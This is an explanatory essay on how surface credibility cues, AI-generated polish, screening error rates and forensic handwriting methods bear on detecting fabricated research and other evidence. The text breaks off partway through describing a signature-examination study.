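# Surface credibility cues and the detection of plausible fabricated evidence

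## What credibility cues are and why screening for fabrications is hard

Fabricated evidence is a document, image, dataset, result or reference presented as the record of something that did not happen or does not exist. Readers of a research paper almost never saw the experiment, so they judge the paper partly by surface credibility cues. These are features of presentation, such as layout, fluency or apparent precision, that readers take as a sign of reliability. The cues were of some use when they were hard to produce without doing the work, but generative AI, software that writes text and draws images on request, has made many of them easy to produce. Detection now depends more on other signals, and on how many mistakes a check makes across thousands of items.

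### One paper and five ways to check it

In late 2024, an MIT economics student's preprint, a paper released before peer review, made news well outside economics. Toner-Rodgers (2024) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* that a large American company had given 1,018 of its scientists an AI tool for inventing materials, team by team in random order. He reported that scientists using the tool discovered 44% more materials, and that patent filings rose by 39% and product prototypes by 17%. The *Wall Street Journal* ran a favourable article in which two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work.

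In May 2025, MIT disowned the paper, declaring in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor, who had taken doubts about the paper to the administration, said the same. MIT kept the outcome of its review confidential and referred to misconduct without using the word "fabrication". A blogger with a background in materials science went further. In The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, he or she judged it most plausible that the whole dataset was invented, but admitted that it might still have come from a real laboratory.

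The preprint has many surface cues, including an exact headcount, a National Science Foundation grant number, an ethics approval number and a footnote thanking a long list of economists. Some or all of these details may be true, but they could all appear in the preprint whether or not the 1,018 scientists exist.

A production trace is a mark left unintentionally by the way an item was made, such as a reused image region or a mangled technical term. The blogger suspected one in a plot of how novel the new materials were, which closely resembled a plot in a drug-development paper that Toner-Rodgers cited. The blogger argued that the shape might suit drugs but hardly a mixture of alloys and polymers. This trace is weak because two plots can look alike by chance. Type can be a stronger trace. Retraction Watch, a news site that follows retractions, reported in *Journal's investigation into paper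 finds modern text in images* (2026) that the *American Economic Review* had retracted Michela Giorcelli's 2019 paper on management training in post-war Italy after a font specialist found modern type in images of supposedly mid-century material. Such a trace helps to date an image but does not identify who made it.

A consistency check tests whether the parts of an item can all be true together. Most of the blogger's complaints about the Toner-Rodgers preprint concern consistency. Very few American companies could employ a thousand people on materials discovery alone, and those few would be unlikely to spread them so evenly over metals, biomaterials and the other categories. Every outcome was also clear and statistically significant, which is rare in a trial of anything so complicated.

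Checking the preprint's arithmetic takes less expertise than raising those objections, and its dismissal figures are consistent. Toner-Rodgers wrote that the laboratory dismissed 3% of its researchers and that 83% of those dismissed came from the quarter with the weakest judgement. That means about 2.5% of all researchers were dismissed from a group that made up 25% of them, so the group's dismissal rate was about 10%. A passage that the blogger quotes from the preprint gives the group "nearly a 10% chance" of losing their jobs.

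Another arithmetic check is less conclusive. Output supposedly rose by 81% among the top tenth of scientists and barely grew in the bottom third, yet Toner-Rodgers also reported that the gap between high and low performers, which he called "90:10 performance inequality", more than doubled. If he meant a ratio, then on the simplest reading it could not have risen by more than 81%, but an absolute difference could have doubled. An honest author might leave that unclear, and a faker can make figures agree, so neither ambiguous nor consistent figures are strong evidence of whether a paper is fabricated.

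An external check compares a claim with an independent source, such as a register, a library catalogue or the supposed issuer. It can be very effective. When Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015) came to doubt a 2014 study by Michael LaCour and Donald Green, they asked the survey firm that had supposedly helped to run it. The firm said it did not know the project, had never had an employee by the name they gave, and could not do much of the recruitment that the study described. Checking a register is easier. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) includes a story about a journal's investigation of a heart-device paper that carried the registration number of the wrong trial.

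Provenance is the documented history of an item, from the event or measurement that produced it to the reader. Toner-Rodgers offered none that an outsider could follow, because he did not name the company. Economists often agree to keep a company anonymous in return for confidential data, so the anonymity alone looked unremarkable. But it meant ordinary readers could not do what Broockman and his colleagues did and ask the firm.

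### Fabrication, error, selective reporting and help from AI

A failed check does not show whether the error was deliberate. A wrong registration number can be a copying slip, and a duplicated graph can come from pasting the same file twice. Each further duplication makes an innocent explanation harder to believe. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, described how Steven Zielske, a cancer researcher at Wayne State University, noticed two identical graphs for different cell lines in a 2018 paper. He compared the coincidence to filling two glasses with your eyes closed and reaching exactly the same level. Another graph and a table in the paper also held identical data. The journal withdrew the paper, citing "falsified materials and/or data".

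The US federal rule for research with Public Health Service support, HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Misconduct under the rule "does not include honest error or differences of opinion", as quoted in Report on Research Compliance (2024), a trade newsletter. An investigating committee therefore has to examine a person's conduct, while a reader deciding whether to rely on a result has the narrower question of whether what was reported actually happened.

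Selective reporting passes that test and can mislead just as badly. Suppose a researcher measures twenty unrelated outcomes, none of which the treatment affects, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The researcher can publish that one and stay silent about the other nineteen. Every number in the paper will match the raw data, and the laboratory notebooks will be in order. A list of planned outcomes, filed in advance, could expose the omission; a search for invented data would find nothing. (Leaving out results can shade into falsification, so this boundary is partly one of degree.)

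Using AI does not in itself amount to fabricating evidence. A chemist who asks a language model to tidy the account of a real experiment, or to draw a diagram of the apparatus, has fabricated nothing. But if the same software draws a microscope image and the chemist presents it as an observation, that image is fabricated evidence. A reference that the model invented is also fabricated evidence, even if the chemist never noticed, because the cited work does not exist.

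Accusations can conflate fabrication with AI use. Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026) describes a complaint that a book by Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, contained hallucinated references and other signs of AI use. Dignum disputed the claim about the references, and Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed the case. A library catalogue can usually show whether a cited work exists, but not whether a person wrote a given sentence, and knowing who wrote the sentence would not establish whether it is true.

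### Why a cue has to cost a faker more

In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Michael Spence (1973) worked out when an outward sign can separate good from bad. He imagined an employer who cannot see how productive applicants are and looks at their education instead. He called features that applicants can change, usually at some cost, "signals", and features they cannot change, such as age, "indices". His critical assumption was that a signal must cost less for more productive people. Otherwise, everyone acquires the same amount of it and the employer learns nothing from it.

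His numerical example has two groups. Members of Group I are worth 1 to the employer, and *y* units of education cost them *y*. Members of Group II are worth 2, and the same education costs them only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and 1 to everyone else. Group I will skip education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, or *y*\* > 1. Group II will acquire it if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, or *y*\* < 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the groups perfectly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

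If Group I finds a way to get the same education for *y*/2, no threshold can keep them out and still draw Group II in, because the first requires a threshold above 2 and the second requires one below 2.

An honest author corresponds to Group II, a faker to Group I and a polished manuscript to the diploma. When software writes equally well for both authors, the manuscript no longer helps tell them apart. A cue is informative only if it takes a faker more effort to produce than it takes an honest author. Raw instrument files, for example, take an honest laboratory almost no extra work because the instrument produces them anyway, whereas a faker has to construct files that agree with one another and with the paper. The files remain informative as long as constructing them is hard.

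The analogy with hiring is imperfect because Spence's employer eventually learns how good each worker is and corrects any mistaken belief about diplomas, while readers of papers often get no such correction. Peer reviewers, as GIJN pointed out, are volunteers who typically assume that research is real and do not look for fraud. Readers can therefore keep trusting a cue long after it has stopped indicating quality.

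In *Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community*, Judith Donath of the MIT Media Lab applied a related idea from biology to online discussion groups. An assessment signal, as she used the term, draws directly on the trait it displays, so the sender must have that trait. A stag, for example, has to be strong to carry huge horns. A conventional signal is linked to the trait only by custom. Anyone can wear a powerlifter's T-shirt, and if enough weak people do, the shirt no longer indicates strength. Her example closest to research is a job applicant, who can type an impressive history into a résumé but must know the subject to get through a long interview.

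The grant and ethics numbers in Toner-Rodgers's footnote are conventional signals by this test, since anyone can type digits. They still have some value because someone could look them up and lying about them would carry a penalty. Donath likewise observed that people have more to lose from inflating medical qualifications than from padding an application to wait tables.

She also observed that a message from a well-known institution's domain shares in its reputation, much as a letter on headed paper does. In the Toner-Rodgers case, The BS Detector relayed a social-media report that Corning, a real materials company, had filed a complaint against him in January 2025 for registering a web domain that combined its name with the word "research". The blogger could only guess at the purpose, but a domain name costs very little to register and can lend credibility as a letterhead does.

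Production traces work more like Spence's indices, at least while fakers are unaware of them. One detector that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac described in The Scientist's *Detection or Deception* searches for phrases such as "bosom disease", which a paraphrasing program had substituted for "breast cancer". Nobody chose that phrase to impress a reader, but fakers who know about the detector can easily avoid it. The magazine reported that misconduct had already begun to change by the time such tools existed.

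### How often a flag is right

Conventional signals survive partly because they are cheap to read. No editor can interview every author, and a publisher with many submissions will want an automatic check that flags the suspicious ones. Sensitivity is the share of fabricated items that such a check flags. Specificity is the share of genuine items that it correctly leaves unflagged. The base rate is the share of fabricated items among all the items screened. An editor looking at a flag needs a further number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged items that really are fabricated:

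positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Take 100,000 papers, 2% of them fabricated, and a check with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The numbers are illustrative, though the base rate matches an estimate of "around one in 50 papers" for paper mills, businesses that produce papers and sell authorship of them. It comes from the head of a company that sells analysis to publishers, in Genetic Literacy Project's *Is AI the solution to combating soaring cases of scientific publishing fraud?*

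| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Genuine | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,700 flags, 1,800 are correct, or about 27%. Most flags are wrong even though both of the check's error rates look low, because there are 49 genuine papers for every fake. The 5% of genuine papers flagged by mistake therefore outnumber the 90% of fakes that are caught.

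Catching more fakes hardly changes this. Even if the check caught all 2,000, only 29% of its 6,900 flags would be right. Specificity matters far more. For 90% of flags to be right while the check still catches 1,800 fakes, it could flag only 200 of the 98,000 genuine papers. That requires a specificity of about 99.8%, which means about one twenty-fifth as many false alarms as before.

It is also hard to know whether a check is that good. A developer who tests one on 100 genuine papers and sees no false alarms still cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of about 3% at 95% confidence. In the example, that rate would produce 2,940 wrong flags and a positive predictive value of 38%.

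An editor can make flags more reliable by screening papers from sources where fabrication is more common. In a batch where 20% of papers are fabricated, 82% of the original check's flags would be correct. Adding a second check with the same error rates also helps. If the editor acts only when both checks flag a paper, and their errors are unrelated, the double flags in the original batch would include 1,620 fakes and 245 genuine papers, so 87% would be correct. However, the editor would miss 380 fakes instead of 200. The errors can also easily be related, since two checks that both respond to clumsy English will tend to flag the same honest authors.

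Scale matters first because easier generation increases the number of fakes. Suppose that number rises fivefold, to 10,000, while the number of genuine papers stays at 98,000. The check now produces 13,900 flags, and the share that are correct rises to 65%. But editors have about twice as many flags to work through, and the check misses 1,000 fakes, up from 200. This assumes that the new fakes are as easy to catch as the old ones.

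Someone then has to follow up every flag. In a study in *The BMJ*, summarised by SciTechDaily, Adrian Barnett and his colleagues screened 2.6 million cancer papers for writing patterns typical of papers already retracted for suspected fabrication, and flagged more than 250,000. At one working day per flag, which is probably an optimistic assumption, the follow-up would take over 1,100 person-years. Single cases can take far longer. MIT began its review in early February 2025 and made a public statement in mid-May. The *American Economic Review* started investigating Giorcelli's paper in early 2025, and Retraction Watch reported the retraction in December 2026.

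Biologists call the effort of testing a signal the cost of probing, and Donath noted that it can be especially high when the suspect is honest. If you challenge the wearer of a powerlifter's T-shirt to a fight and he really is a powerlifter, you lose. In research, an honest suspect is also burdened, because he or she has to answer questions about sound work. In the example of 100,000 papers, 4,900 sound papers would be questioned this way.

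## How readers use polish to judge truth, and how AI weakens the link

Most readers notice a few features of a page, decide what those features mean, and move on without ever testing whether those signals are reliable. Research on how people judge websites documented this habit long before language models existed, and the habit helps explain why it matters when polish is easy to produce.

### What people notice

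In *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*, Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues (2002) asked 2,684 people to compare live websites. Each participant saw two sites selected at random from ten on the same subject, such as health or finance, then chose the more credible one and could leave comments. Coders sorted the 2,440 comments by topic, and one comment could count under several.

The site's look (layout, typography, colours and images) came up in 46.1% of comments, accuracy in 14.3%, and the identity of whoever ran the site in 8.8%. Fewer than 1% mentioned a privacy policy, although people in a national poll earlier that year had called such policies vital.

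Fogg and colleagues explained the mismatch with Prominence-Interpretation Theory. A feature affects a reader's judgement only if the reader notices it, and the size and direction of the effect depend on how the reader interprets it. A pollster who asks about privacy policies draws attention to them, and so measures only how people interpret them. On a real site, few visitors look for the policy, so it rarely affects their judgement, but they all see the colour scheme.

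Comments about appearance were more common for finance sites (54.6%) than for news sites (39.6%), so having money at stake did not seem to make people examine the content more closely. In a parallel study, 15 health and finance professionals judged sites in their own fields. They cared much less about appearance and more about the breadth and quality of information.

These percentages describe the reasons people gave, which may differ from what actually swayed them. The researchers also had no independent measure of which sites deserved trust, so they could not say how often good design led people to trust sites that didn't deserve it.

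### Why leaving the page worked better

The professionals in that study could judge the content because they knew the subject. *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) studied what skilled readers do without that knowledge. The researchers observed 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates as they evaluated unfamiliar websites and searched for information on social and political questions. The historians and students often trusted official-looking logos and domain names. The fact-checkers reached better-supported conclusions in a fraction of the time.

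One task involved the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that had split from the much larger American Academy of Pediatrics over adoption by same-sex couples. According to MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do*, many historians judged the two sites by features such as fonts and footnotes, and a number of them concluded that the College was more reputable. It is sensible for historians to look at footnotes, because editors and other specialists keep some check on citations in scholarly publishing, but nobody does that for an unfamiliar website.

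The historians and students mostly read "vertically", staying on a site to evaluate it. The fact-checkers read "laterally", scanning the site quickly and then opening new tabs to see what other people said about the source. The site minimumwage.com shows why lateral reading helps. Its "About" page describes it as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a non-profit research organisation. A careful vertical reader might check the spelling, the date and the mission statement and find nothing wrong, but the site's owner chose all of those, along with anything else the reader would find by spending longer on the page.

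A lateral reader types the institute's name into a search engine and scans the results before clicking any. One likely result is a 2013 *Salon* article that calls the institute an industry public-relations firm posing as a think tank. The institute cannot easily rewrite that article, so it is harder to fake than anything on the site. The reader has also replaced a difficult question, whether the site's labour economics is sound, with an easier one, who is paying for it. A reader who then returns to the site can read its claims with the sponsor in mind.

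Lateral reading takes some skill. Stanford News (2017) reported that even the historians and students who left the page often searched badly, for example by not putting quotation marks around an exact phrase. The study was also small, and its fact-checkers were professionals, so it could not show whether ordinary readers would benefit from the method.

A later trial gives some reason to think they would. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues had high-school teachers in one urban district give six 50-minute lessons on the method. The 271 students who took the lessons improved significantly more at judging online sources than 228 students in matched ordinary classes. Matching is weaker than random assignment because the two sets of classes may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

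Lateral reading checks the source, but a good source can still pass on fabricated evidence. Anyone who looked up Toner-Rodgers's preprint in late 2024 would have found an MIT affiliation, coverage in the *Wall Street Journal* and praise from two eminent economists, all of which would have made the paper more convincing.

### A flawed paper in the right form

Journals are supposed to spare readers this problem by having specialists examine the content. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon tested this for *Science* by sending versions of an invented paper about a cancer drug from lichen to 304 open-access journals that charge authors to publish. The paper had the usual form of a research article, but its main graph contradicted its main claim, that higher doses had a stronger effect on cancer cells. The graph showed about the same effect at every dose. A reviewer could have caught this by comparing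 the graph with the text.

By the time *Science* went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it, according to Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013). This means 62% of the journals that reached a decision accepted it. The other 49 had either not yet decided or apparently shut down. BMJ (2013) reported that only 36 of the 304 submissions drew comments that recognised the flaws, and journals accepted 16 of those anyway.

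Bohannon's test shows that many journals would accept a paper in the right form without anyone examining its content. It does not show that the form fooled reviewers, because most of the decisions came without any peer review, so in many cases probably no reviewer read the paper. To measure the effect of polish itself, Bohannon would have needed to send out a clumsily written version with the same flaws. He also had no comparison group of traditional subscription journals, a limitation he acknowledged to Retraction Watch, so the result cannot show that open-access journals were worse.

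### Polish after language models

Good writing used to be some evidence of good research, if only because careful people tend to be careful about both. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it still is. They collected 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024 and looked for signs of AI help in the abstracts. They identified these signs by having OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and comparing word frequencies in the rewrites with those in the human originals.

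They measured the complexity of the writing with the Flesch Reading Ease score, whose standard formula is:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about 34, while one with 30 words per sentence and 2.0 syllables per word scores about 7. Kusumegi and colleagues reversed the sign so that a higher number meant more complex prose. The formula doesn't depend on what the sentences mean, so it is a fairly pure measure of surface features.

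As a stand-in for quality, they checked whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI help, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers show the reversal as fitted curves and give no single effect size. They also estimate that after authors started using language models, they posted 36% to 60% more preprints than comparable non-users, depending on the archive.

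Kusumegi and colleagues say they have not shown cause and effect. Their detector probably misses authors who edit AI text heavily, which suggests another explanation for the reversal. The most ornate AI-assisted papers may come from people who pasted in AI text without revising it, and who may have been careless with the research too. Reviewers may also have disliked the style. Publication is a rough measure of quality, especially for a preprint that had been public for only a few weeks when the data ended. Papers that fail to get published are usually weak or unlucky, so the study provides no direct evidence about fabrication.

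Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied hiring in *Making Talk Cheap*, which gave them a better measure of what happened afterwards. Their data cover about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications. Each applicant names a price and writes a short proposal. They used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to score proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely they addressed the particular job. In a sample that people also scored, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

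Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, applicants who spent longer on a proposal tended to get a higher score, even among applications by the same person. The average applicant took only about a minute and a half to read the job post and reply, but that was enough effort to make the proposal informative, much as Spence's theory predicts. In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that writes proposals automatically. In the later data, proposals from the tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and those that took longer tended to score lower.

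| Galdin and Silbert's estimates | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a proposal score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Price cut that would help as much as a reputation score one standard deviation higher | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Change in a hired worker's chance of finishing with five stars, per extra point of proposal score | +1.7 percentage points | about 0 |

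The last row is the most important for judging evidence. Good proposals had stopped predicting good work, at least among the workers who were hired, so employers had a reason other than prejudice against AI to lose interest in them. The later sample has only 1,659 hired workers, but that is enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written applications carry no information at all. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often than before, and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a model fitted to data from before ChatGPT, not from observed changes in hiring. Employers still gave proposals some weight in 2024, so the real market had not reached the extreme that the simulation describes. Language models also changed coding work at the same time as they changed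 applications, which weakens the before-and-after comparison.

Both datasets end in mid-2024. Since then, models have become much better at writing, and editors and employers have had time to adapt, so today's effects could be larger or smaller. Polish can mislead software that reviews papers, just as it can mislead human readers.

### When readers dismiss genuine evidence

A reader who learns that polish is easy to produce may start to doubt everything, which also leads to mistakes. In a preregistered experiment, *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, 1,800 people judged political images from social media, half of them AI-generated. They correctly identified 82% of the AI images but only 64% of the authentic photographs, calling the rest fake. They often made this mistake when a photograph clashed with their party loyalties.

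In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real agency photograph or a closely matched AI version. Without any credit or label, 47.2% said the real photograph was AI-generated and 45.8% said the same of the AI image, so people could not tell the two apart. When the real photograph carried a photographer's credit, 42.9% still said it was AI-generated. Participants had to answer yes or no, and many were probably guessing, so the result doesn't show that nearly half firmly believed the photograph was fake.

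Advice on spotting fakes can make this worse. In July 2026, social-media users claimed that garbled newsprint in a photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell proved that AI had made it. Media Bias Fact Check's *Does garbled newspaper text prove Mitch McConnell’s photograph was AI-generated?* (2026) carried a fact-check that rated the claim false because the camera had not captured the newspaper in enough detail, so the print blurred when enlarged. AI can garble text in images, but these users had learned to look for garbled text without learning its other causes.

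When evidence seems unreliable, people tend to fall back on what they already believe. Riccardo Manghi, of LUISS University, paid participants to classify news items as true or false. Participants were more likely to accept false stories that suited their politics and to reject true ones that did not. Outside verdicts help only partly. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), people's ratings of headlines shifted strongly with ChatGPT's accuracy labels, but the size of the shift depended on whether the headline favoured their own side. For readers who don't know how the model reached its verdict, the label is also another surface cue.

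Public figures can exploit this doubt by calling real evidence fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend". *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal involving one of four former politicians. In most of the experiments, some participants then saw an invented statement in which the politician called the story false and misleading, while others saw no response.

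The false claims raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations when the scandal was reported in text. In the first experiment, the share of people who would not support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. The claims mostly failed when the scandal was on video. The exception was a version that blamed political opponents, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in one experiment but had no significant effect in another.

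Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find a dividend for video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring through a speech. Participants then read either a claim that the video was a deepfake or an apology. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 after the deepfake claim, and 3.0 each after the apology.

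This result is more compatible with the earlier one than it seems, because Schiff and colleagues compared the lie about a video with silence, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which amounts to admitting to being drunk at work. Grohmann and colleagues attribute only about a sixth of the gain to people believing the video was manipulated. Schiff and colleagues likewise found no consistent drop in belief in the scandals. So a politician can benefit from calling evidence a deepfake without changing many minds about it, perhaps because the claim gives supporters something to say.

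The tactic can also fail. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that an authentic leaked recording of him was AI-generated. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, examined 105 of the most-liked replies and found that 91.4% expressed distrust of Ardol's claim and only 1.9% accepted it. Many commenters argued that the software of the time could not produce overlapping voices and inside jokes. That argument was reasonable in 2023 but gets weaker as the software improves.

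Mohamed also studied replies to a fake recording of Sudan's army chief. Most people rejected that one too, but only about a tenth of the reasons they gave concerned AI. Far more often, they attacked the person who had posted it. Some believed the recording was real and defended what the general seemed to be saying. Popular replies to two posts are a poor sample of Sudanese opinion, but they show that people can correctly reject a fake for reasons that wouldn't protect them from one that suited their politics.

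### Authors with reputations to lose

Polish may still mean something when the author has a reputation to protect. A well-known economist could lose her career if the data in her carefully written paper turn out not to exist, a risk an anonymous author doesn't face. I expect most editors to reason this way, and employers on Freelancer.com seem to have done so. The table shows that reputation became worth more to applicants as proposals became worth less.

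But in that case readers are relying on the reputation, and the polish adds little. A track record is useful because other people compiled it and the author cannot quickly produce a new one. It is still a rough guide. Galdin and Silbert estimated that visible characteristics such as reputation explained only about 3% of the variation in ability that workers' proposals revealed before ChatGPT. Newcomers have no record, and their share of applications on the platform rose from 13% to 21%. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely on famous names and institutions in the same way, which would hurt the researchers outside English-speaking countries whom language models have helped most.

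Reputation also deters fabrication only if someone is likely to discover it. Giorcelli's paper stood for about seven years before the *American Economic Review* retracted it. The penalty must also fall on those who fabricate, not on honest outlets. In the experiment by Adena and colleagues, readers who thought the photograph was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was real. The researchers could not assign those beliefs at random, so part of the gap may come from readers who already disliked the outlet and were therefore quicker to suspect its photographs.

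## How forgery examiners test documents

An author's good reputation doesn't help establish whether that author produced a document. Forensic document examiners work on that question for police forces, courts and collectors, using methods developed mostly on pen and paper. A full examination starts by comparing the doubtful item, called the questioned document, with samples of the supposed writer's handwriting. The examiner then looks for signs of copying, tests the paper and ink, checks for anything too modern for the claimed date, and traces who has owned the document.

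### Known samples and the Hitler diaries

To decide whether someone wrote a document, an examiner needs other writing known to be that person's. Old letters and forms are useful because the writer had no reason to disguise their writing. A suspect who writes on request can repeat the disputed words exactly, but knows what the sample is for and may alter their handwriting. In both cases, the examiner wants plenty of writing in the same style as the disputed document and from about the same period.

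Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, gave examiners short questioned samples along with three pages by the same writer. When those pages included the same text as the questioned sample, examiners identified the writer more often and wrongly ruled the writer out less often.

Handwriting comparison doesn't help if the known samples come from the wrong person. In April 1983, the West German magazine *Stern* announced that it had found Adolf Hitler's diaries. Its reporter Gerd Heidemann had bought them from Konrad Kujau, a dealer in Nazi memorabilia who had forged them. *Stern* had already consulted handwriting experts, including Max Frei-Sulzer, a former head of forensics for the Zurich police, and the American examiner Ordway Hilton. To protect its secret, the magazine gave them only a few pages, along with other "Hitler"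 documents for comparison. Some of those documents came from Heidemann's own collection and had also been forged by Kujau.

The experts concluded that one person had written both the disputed documents and the samples of Hitler's handwriting. They were right about the samples that Kujau had also forged. A handwriting comparison can show that two documents were written by the same person, but it identifies that person correctly only if the samples are genuine. *Stern* could have avoided this mistake by using only samples that an archive had held since before Kujau began forging.

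### Natural variation and signs of copying

Nobody signs their name exactly the same way twice. An examiner therefore uses the known samples to work out how much each feature varies, then checks whether the questioned writing falls within that range. Linda Mitchell, an examiner interviewed for Scientific American's *Forensic Experts Are Surprisingly Good at Telling whether Two Writing Samples Match*, mentioned the spacing of letters, the way they connect, and the rise or drop of strokes such as the tail of a "g". If a writer always crosses the "t" low but slopes the bar either way, a high bar in the questioned writing is stronger evidence of a different writer than a sloping bar, which is only weak evidence.

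Examiners must treat similarities with the same care. Children who learn from the same copybook share many letter shapes, so a match on those shapes does little to identify the writer. Examiners have no generally accepted formula for weighing this evidence and rely on training and judgement. In the standard method, a second examiner then verifies the conclusion.

A forger concentrates on letter shapes, so the examiner also studies how the pen moved. Fluent writing usually has tapering strokes and changes of pressure. Someone slowly drawing an unfamiliar signature tends to leave wavering lines, blunt ends, pauses in odd places and small repairs, but age, illness or an awkward writing surface can cause the same marks in genuine writing. Two signatures that match at every point are also suspicious, because one may be a tracing of the other.

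### How often examiners are right

For most of the twentieth century, courts accepted handwriting expertise without much evidence that it worked. Michael Risinger, Mark Denbeaux and Michael Saks attacked this practice in a 1989 law review article, arguing that examiners had no expertise if jurors could compare handwriting just as well. In 2009, the US National Research Council still wanted a stronger scientific basis for the field.

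Durina and Caligiuri (2016), in *Laypersons’ Performance in the Determination of Authorship from a Homogenous Group*, tested the critics' suspicion by comparing 49 professional examiners with 46 college students. Participants had to match 43 questioned notes to their writers, using writing from 52 people who had all learned the same style of handwriting at one Brooklyn Catholic school. The professionals averaged 98% and the students 76%. About two-thirds of the students scored no higher than 85%, the lowest professional score. However, participants knew that every note had a match in the set, so they could work partly by elimination, whereas in a criminal case the real writer may not be among the suspects.

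In a study that the FBI funded and helped to run, Hicklin and colleagues assigned 100 comparisons to each of 86 examiners, using writing by 230 people. In 44 of the 100, the same person had written both the questioned and known samples, but the examiners did not know the proportion. The researchers deliberately paired writers with similar handwriting, including some twins.

| Examiner's conclusion | Same writer (2,863 answers) | Different writers (3,713 answers) |
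|---|---|---|
| Written by the known writer | 54.0% | 3.1% |
| Probably written by the known writer | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Probably not written by the known writer | 2.1% | 47.8% |
| Not written by the known writer | 1.1% | 29.6% |

The usual summary of the study gives a false positive rate of 3.1% and a false negative rate of 1.1%, counting only definite wrong answers as errors. Examiners found it much harder to rule a writer out than to identify one, and mostly answered "probably not" instead.

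Error rates varied widely between examiners, and eight of them made 61 of the 114 false identifications. Examiners with less formal training gave definite answers more often, so they were both right and wrong more often. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since examiners had rated most of the comparisons they falsely identified as easy or very easy. The false positive rate rose to 8.7% when the writers being compared were twins.

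About 93% of definite identifications were correct, but that figure depends on how many comparisons involved the same writer. If only one in ten comparisons had, about 66% of definite identifications would have been correct at the same error rates. An investigator who submits samples from many suspects for comparison is closer to the one-in-ten case.

How to count "no conclusion" answers is disputed. They are often the right response to a limited sample, but an examiner who gave no other answer would be useless and still have an error rate of zero. In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, Kukucka (2022) objected to including them in the total. Without them, the 114 false identifications are 3.6% of 3,166 answers. Kukucka also argued that jurors treat "probably written" answers much like definite ones, and adding the wrong ones raised the error rate to 8.2%.

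In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) rejected the claim about jurors and denied that any single error rate could describe the results. They also corrected the calculation, finding that Kukucka's method gives 9.3%. This agrees with the table, where 7.9% of answers were wrong in either degree, since 7.9 ÷ 85.3 is about 9.3%.

Someone who did not write the questioned sample had a 7.9% chance of an answer that pointed to them. This rate includes inconclusive answers in the total, because they do not implicate anyone. When the examiner gave an opinion, the chance was 9.3%. The higher rate applies to a court hearing an examiner testify, because that examiner has already decided to give an opinion.

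Hicklin and colleagues used no signatures and no forged or disguised writing, so their figures provide little evidence about forgers. Found and Rogers (2003), in *The Initial Profiling Trial of a Program to Characterize Forensic Handwriting Examiners’ Skill*, gave 20 government examiners a set of genuine signatures by one person and asked them about roughly 250 others. (The abstract gives 250, but the types listed in the methods add up to 260.) Of these, 50 were genuine and 168 were freehand forgeries by two other people. The signature's owner had written the rest so as to be able to deny them later.

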